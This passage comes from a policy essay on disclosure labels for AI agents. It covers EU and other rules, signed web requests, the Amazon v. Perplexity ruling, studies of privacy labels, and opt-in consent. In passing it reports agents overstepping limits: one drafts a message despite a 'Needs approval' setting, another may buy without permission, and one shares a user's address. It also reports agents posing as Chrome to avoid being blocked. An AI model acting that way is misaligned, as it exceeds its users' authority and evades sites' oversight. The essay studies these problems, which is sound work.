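| Utah's AI law | Business or licensed professional | A clear question, or a high-risk conversation | That it is AI | Up to $2,500 per violation | In force since 2024, narrowed in 2025 |
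| Singapore's framework | Organisation deploying an agent | People use or deal with the agent | That it is an agent, what it can do and what data it can reach | None | Voluntary |
| Chinese phone-agent standards | Maker of the agent | The agent operates another company's app | User and app are both asked to agree | None | Voluntary |

Only the Digital Fairness Act and Singapore's framework directly address what an agent may do for its user. The Digital Fairness Act isn't law and covers only contracts, and Singapore's framework is voluntary. The laws already in force mostly require companies to disclose that something is an AI, which users of Copilot, Gemini or Alexa+ generally know.

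### How a website can recognise an agent

A person can read a label at the top of an email, but a website needs a signal that its software can check. Article 50 does little to require one, because the guidelines exclude machine-to-machine exchanges whose output isn't meant to reach a person. So a shop that takes orders automatically may have no right to know that an agent is placing an order.

The simplest signal is the user-agent string, a short line of text that a browser sends with each request to give its name and version. A program can set this string to any text, which is how six of the agents in the *AI Agent Index* could present themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers.

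A signed request is much harder to fake. The provider creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. When its agent visits a shop, the agent uses the secret key to sign details of the request, such as the shop's address and the time. The shop looks up the published key and uses it to check the signature. Another program can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, and the signed time lets the shop reject an old request that someone has copied and sent again. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests, and engineers have since been adapting it for agents.

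A valid signature proves only that the request came from a particular provider's agent. A ticket seller that received a signed request from Sam's browser would know that software was buying the seat, but not that Sam had asked only for the price.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that could carry more information, such as who is using the agent and whom to contact about it. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold attestations of an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. If Robb's minimum price had been in such an attestation, a buyer's software could have rejected Muse's lower offer as unauthorised. But Robb would have had to state his limits precisely, and he might not have wanted buyers to know his lowest price. Identifiers could also let websites track people's agents from shop to shop, much as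 cookies let them track people now.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on this problem in early 2026. In a concept paper, its cybersecurity centre asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their access and link each action to a responsible person. The work is mainly for companies and their own computer systems. It could help an employer find out which agent sent an email, but it won't put a notice on Ruth's screen.

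Meta didn't need any of these standards to identify Muse to Robb's buyer. It runs both Muse and Facebook Marketplace, so it could have put a badge on every message Muse sent there.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites and agent companies disagree about whether an agent has to identify itself. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and bar them from customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

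Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking) and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains a party while a case continues. The judge held that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes both decisions. The deciding question in the appeal was who was using Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating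 the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). They concluded that the user was probably the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The case has gone back to the lower court, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Amazon disagreed with the ruling and told Engadget it was confident in its case (*Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). The Ninth Circuit decided only that an agent like Comet probably doesn't break these two laws when its user directs it, and didn't decide that agents may hide what they are. Amazon's terms still require agents to identify themselves, and a company can enforce its terms through contract law.

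This reasoning helps people who deliberately send an agent shopping, but it could hurt Sam. If he is the one accessing the shop, he may also be breaking its terms by using an agent that doesn't identify itself. The shop could close his account over a feature he had never heard of. Replying that he didn't direct the assistant to buy anything might help him, but it would weaken the provider's defence, since the Ninth Circuit relied on the user's direction.

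Amazon has decent reasons to want agents to identify themselves. It complained that it couldn't distinguish Comet's activity from a person's, which makes disputed orders harder to investigate. But Amazon also sells through Alexa+, so it gains if rival shopping agents can't use its store. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two ACLU organisations asked the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

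Perplexity's behaviour shows why voluntary identification is unreliable. An agent that identifies itself risks being blocked, and it can avoid the block by looking like Chrome. A law requiring agents to identify themselves would work better if it also limited the grounds on which shops could block them.

### How people have responded to other labels

A user-facing label helps only if it is accurate and people notice and understand it. Suppose half of users notice a label, 70% of those understand it, and it is accurate for 90% of those who understand it. About 32% of users would then know what the feature does (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32), and some of them would do nothing about it. These percentages are invented, but studies of older labels suggest that real ones could be worse.

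In Felt and colleagues' study of Android permissions, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. In a related survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The permission lists appeared before every installation and used technical terms, so a notice that appears rarely and uses plain words should do better.

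Apple has required a standard privacy label for apps in its store since December 2020. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022). Many found the terms and structure confusing, and the labels weren't connected to the settings people needed to act on what they read. An agent label should therefore include the control that turns the agent off.

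Accuracy has been a problem too. In *See No Evil* (2023), Mozilla compared the privacy labels of 40 popular Android apps, which developers fill in themselves, with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. An agent's provider may find it even harder to write an accurate label, because the software chooses its own steps. Michael and Roesner saw Claude create a draft without asking even though the setting was "Needs approval", so a provider can sincerely promise that its agent will ask first and still be wrong.

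People sometimes act on labels. Bian, Ma and Tang, in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared apps on iPhones with the same apps on Android and found that weekly downloads fell by 14% on iPhones after the privacy labels appeared. Apple was making other privacy changes around that time, so the labels may not account for the whole fall.

There is stronger evidence that people notice outward-facing labels and act on them, though the results are not always encouraging for those who would have to use the labels. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A voice chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as skilled staff, but when it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%.

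The result also explains why companies might avoid labels, and some users may want to avoid them too. In 13 experiments reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less. A plumber with one free appointment and two enquiries might answer the one that seems to come from a human. Ruth would then have a reason not to want a label on her enquiry, even though the plumber has a good reason to want one.

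### A label in 35 words

A browser's assistant that gains the ability to act could show this before its first action:

"Until now, this assistant only answered questions. It can now also make bookings, buy things and send messages, using your saved logins and cards. It asks before paying, but not before making bookings or sending messages. [Turn on] [Not now]"

The label starts with what has changed, which Google left out of its 2025 email about Gemini. It also corrects the mistakes that Sam and the man with the table for four made. Both can refuse with one click, and nothing happens if they ignore the label.

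The label has several faults, however. "It asks before paying" may not always be true, because the software sometimes makes mistakes. Google warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission, so an honest version might have to read "It is designed to ask before paying", which sounds like small print. "Booking" is ambiguous, because a restaurant may charge people who don't turn up. A user might also agree to let the assistant send messages and, like Robb, not imagine that one of them would contain his home address.

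The label covers only some of the six facts that a user needs. It leaves out how to reverse an action and who pays for a mistake, because explaining either would make it much longer. One button also grants three permissions, so someone who wants help with restaurant bookings has to let the assistant send messages too. Only the person at the screen sees the label, and if a kitchen speaker read it aloud, anyone out of the room wouldn't hear it.

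The restaurant and others who receive the assistant's messages would need their own label, such as "Sent by an AI assistant for Matt Robb, who may not have read this message." The Commission's guidelines call for the first half. The second half is at least as useful, because the buyer would know from it to check that Robb is at home before crossing Toronto at night.

That second half could also help the user in a legal dispute. The plumber's best argument against Ruth is that he received a clear yes from her usual address. If the email included a warning that Ruth might not have read it, he would have less reason to order a £900 part without calling her. But he might then call about every appointment, and the program would save her much less time.

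### Fatigue, definitions and blame

Stroebele Romero (2026) warns in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that one of the rules in the Digital Fairness Act could become the new cookie banner. A compulsory choice of autonomy could become one too if every shop and app asked for it separately. But a label for new powers would appear much less often than a permission prompt. A person with ten products that each gain a power twice a year would see 20 labels a year, while Ruth's program could show her more than 20 prompts in a day.

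Outward-facing labels are more likely to lose their effect, because recipients would soon stop noticing them if every email that AI helped write carried one. The guidelines reduce this risk by excluding messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent, so the label would mark only messages that may have been sent without anyone reading them.

Definitions are a harder problem. The Commission excludes fixed, rule-based replies from Article 50, but a law firm that Dolejš cites says the "automated systems" in the Digital Fairness Act could include simple rule-based shopping tools. The same tool could fall under one law and not the other. If a labelling law borrowed the DRCF's definition of an agent, which includes recommender systems, every list of suggested films might need an agent label. A law that applied to specific actions, such as sending, buying, deleting and sharing, would avoid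 most of these problems, because a provider can tell whether its software sends messages more easily than whether it is an "agent".

The technology industry also objects that new rules would duplicate existing ones. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) makes this case on behalf of a technology trade association. The rules would overlap to some extent, since misleading a customer about what software does is already illegal. But no existing EU rule clearly requires a browser to ask Sam how much authority he wants to give it.

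The most serious objection is that labels shift responsibility to the people who read them. Writing for the digital rights group EDRi, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Act leaves users with too much of the work. A label can also become evidence against a user. If Sam had clicked "Turn on" under a notice about buying, he would find it harder to argue that he couldn't reasonably have expected the assistant to buy a ticket. The Act would require a permanent record of his chosen autonomy level for his protection, but the provider could also use that record against him.

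That is fair if he made a real choice and the software stayed within it, but not if the software malfunctioned, because no label lets a user inspect or repair it. Legal 500 reports that the Act's recitals preserve consumers' rights even when they choose full autonomy. A labelling law could go further and bar providers from using a label as a defence when their software does more than the label describes.

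### Asking instead of telling

Making agentic features opt-in would solve some of these problems even if people don't read the labels. With opt-in, if Sam had missed or ignored the label, his assistant would have just kept answering questions. The drawback is that people who would benefit from a feature may never turn it on, which is the providers' best argument for turning features on by default. Opt-in also does less for people who know that a feature acts but are mistaken about how far its authority goes, such as Robb, who turned on Muse himself.

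Asking him to consent to each new power separately would have helped him more. Before Muse first gave out his address, it could have shown him the message and asked whether it could share his address with buyers. Unlike a general notice, that question would have come when his answer mattered and included a real example. Even if he had also said yes to later requests, he would have known what he was agreeing to.

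Companies can still bias the answer. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found in an experiment on cookie banners that removing the reject button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A provider that wanted people to choose full autonomy could make the button for it large and blue and put the other choices behind "More options". Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, so it might prevent the worst designs.

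Busch has proposed that agents also show their actions, let people override them and log their reasons, according to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*. These measures would help users after they have agreed, when a label is no longer on the screen. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would protect people well from problems with AI agents.

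With separate consent, Ruth might be asked four questions in all the time she uses the program: whether it may send replies, agree to prices, share personal details, and delete messages. She would answer each one when it first came up, with the actual email in front of her.
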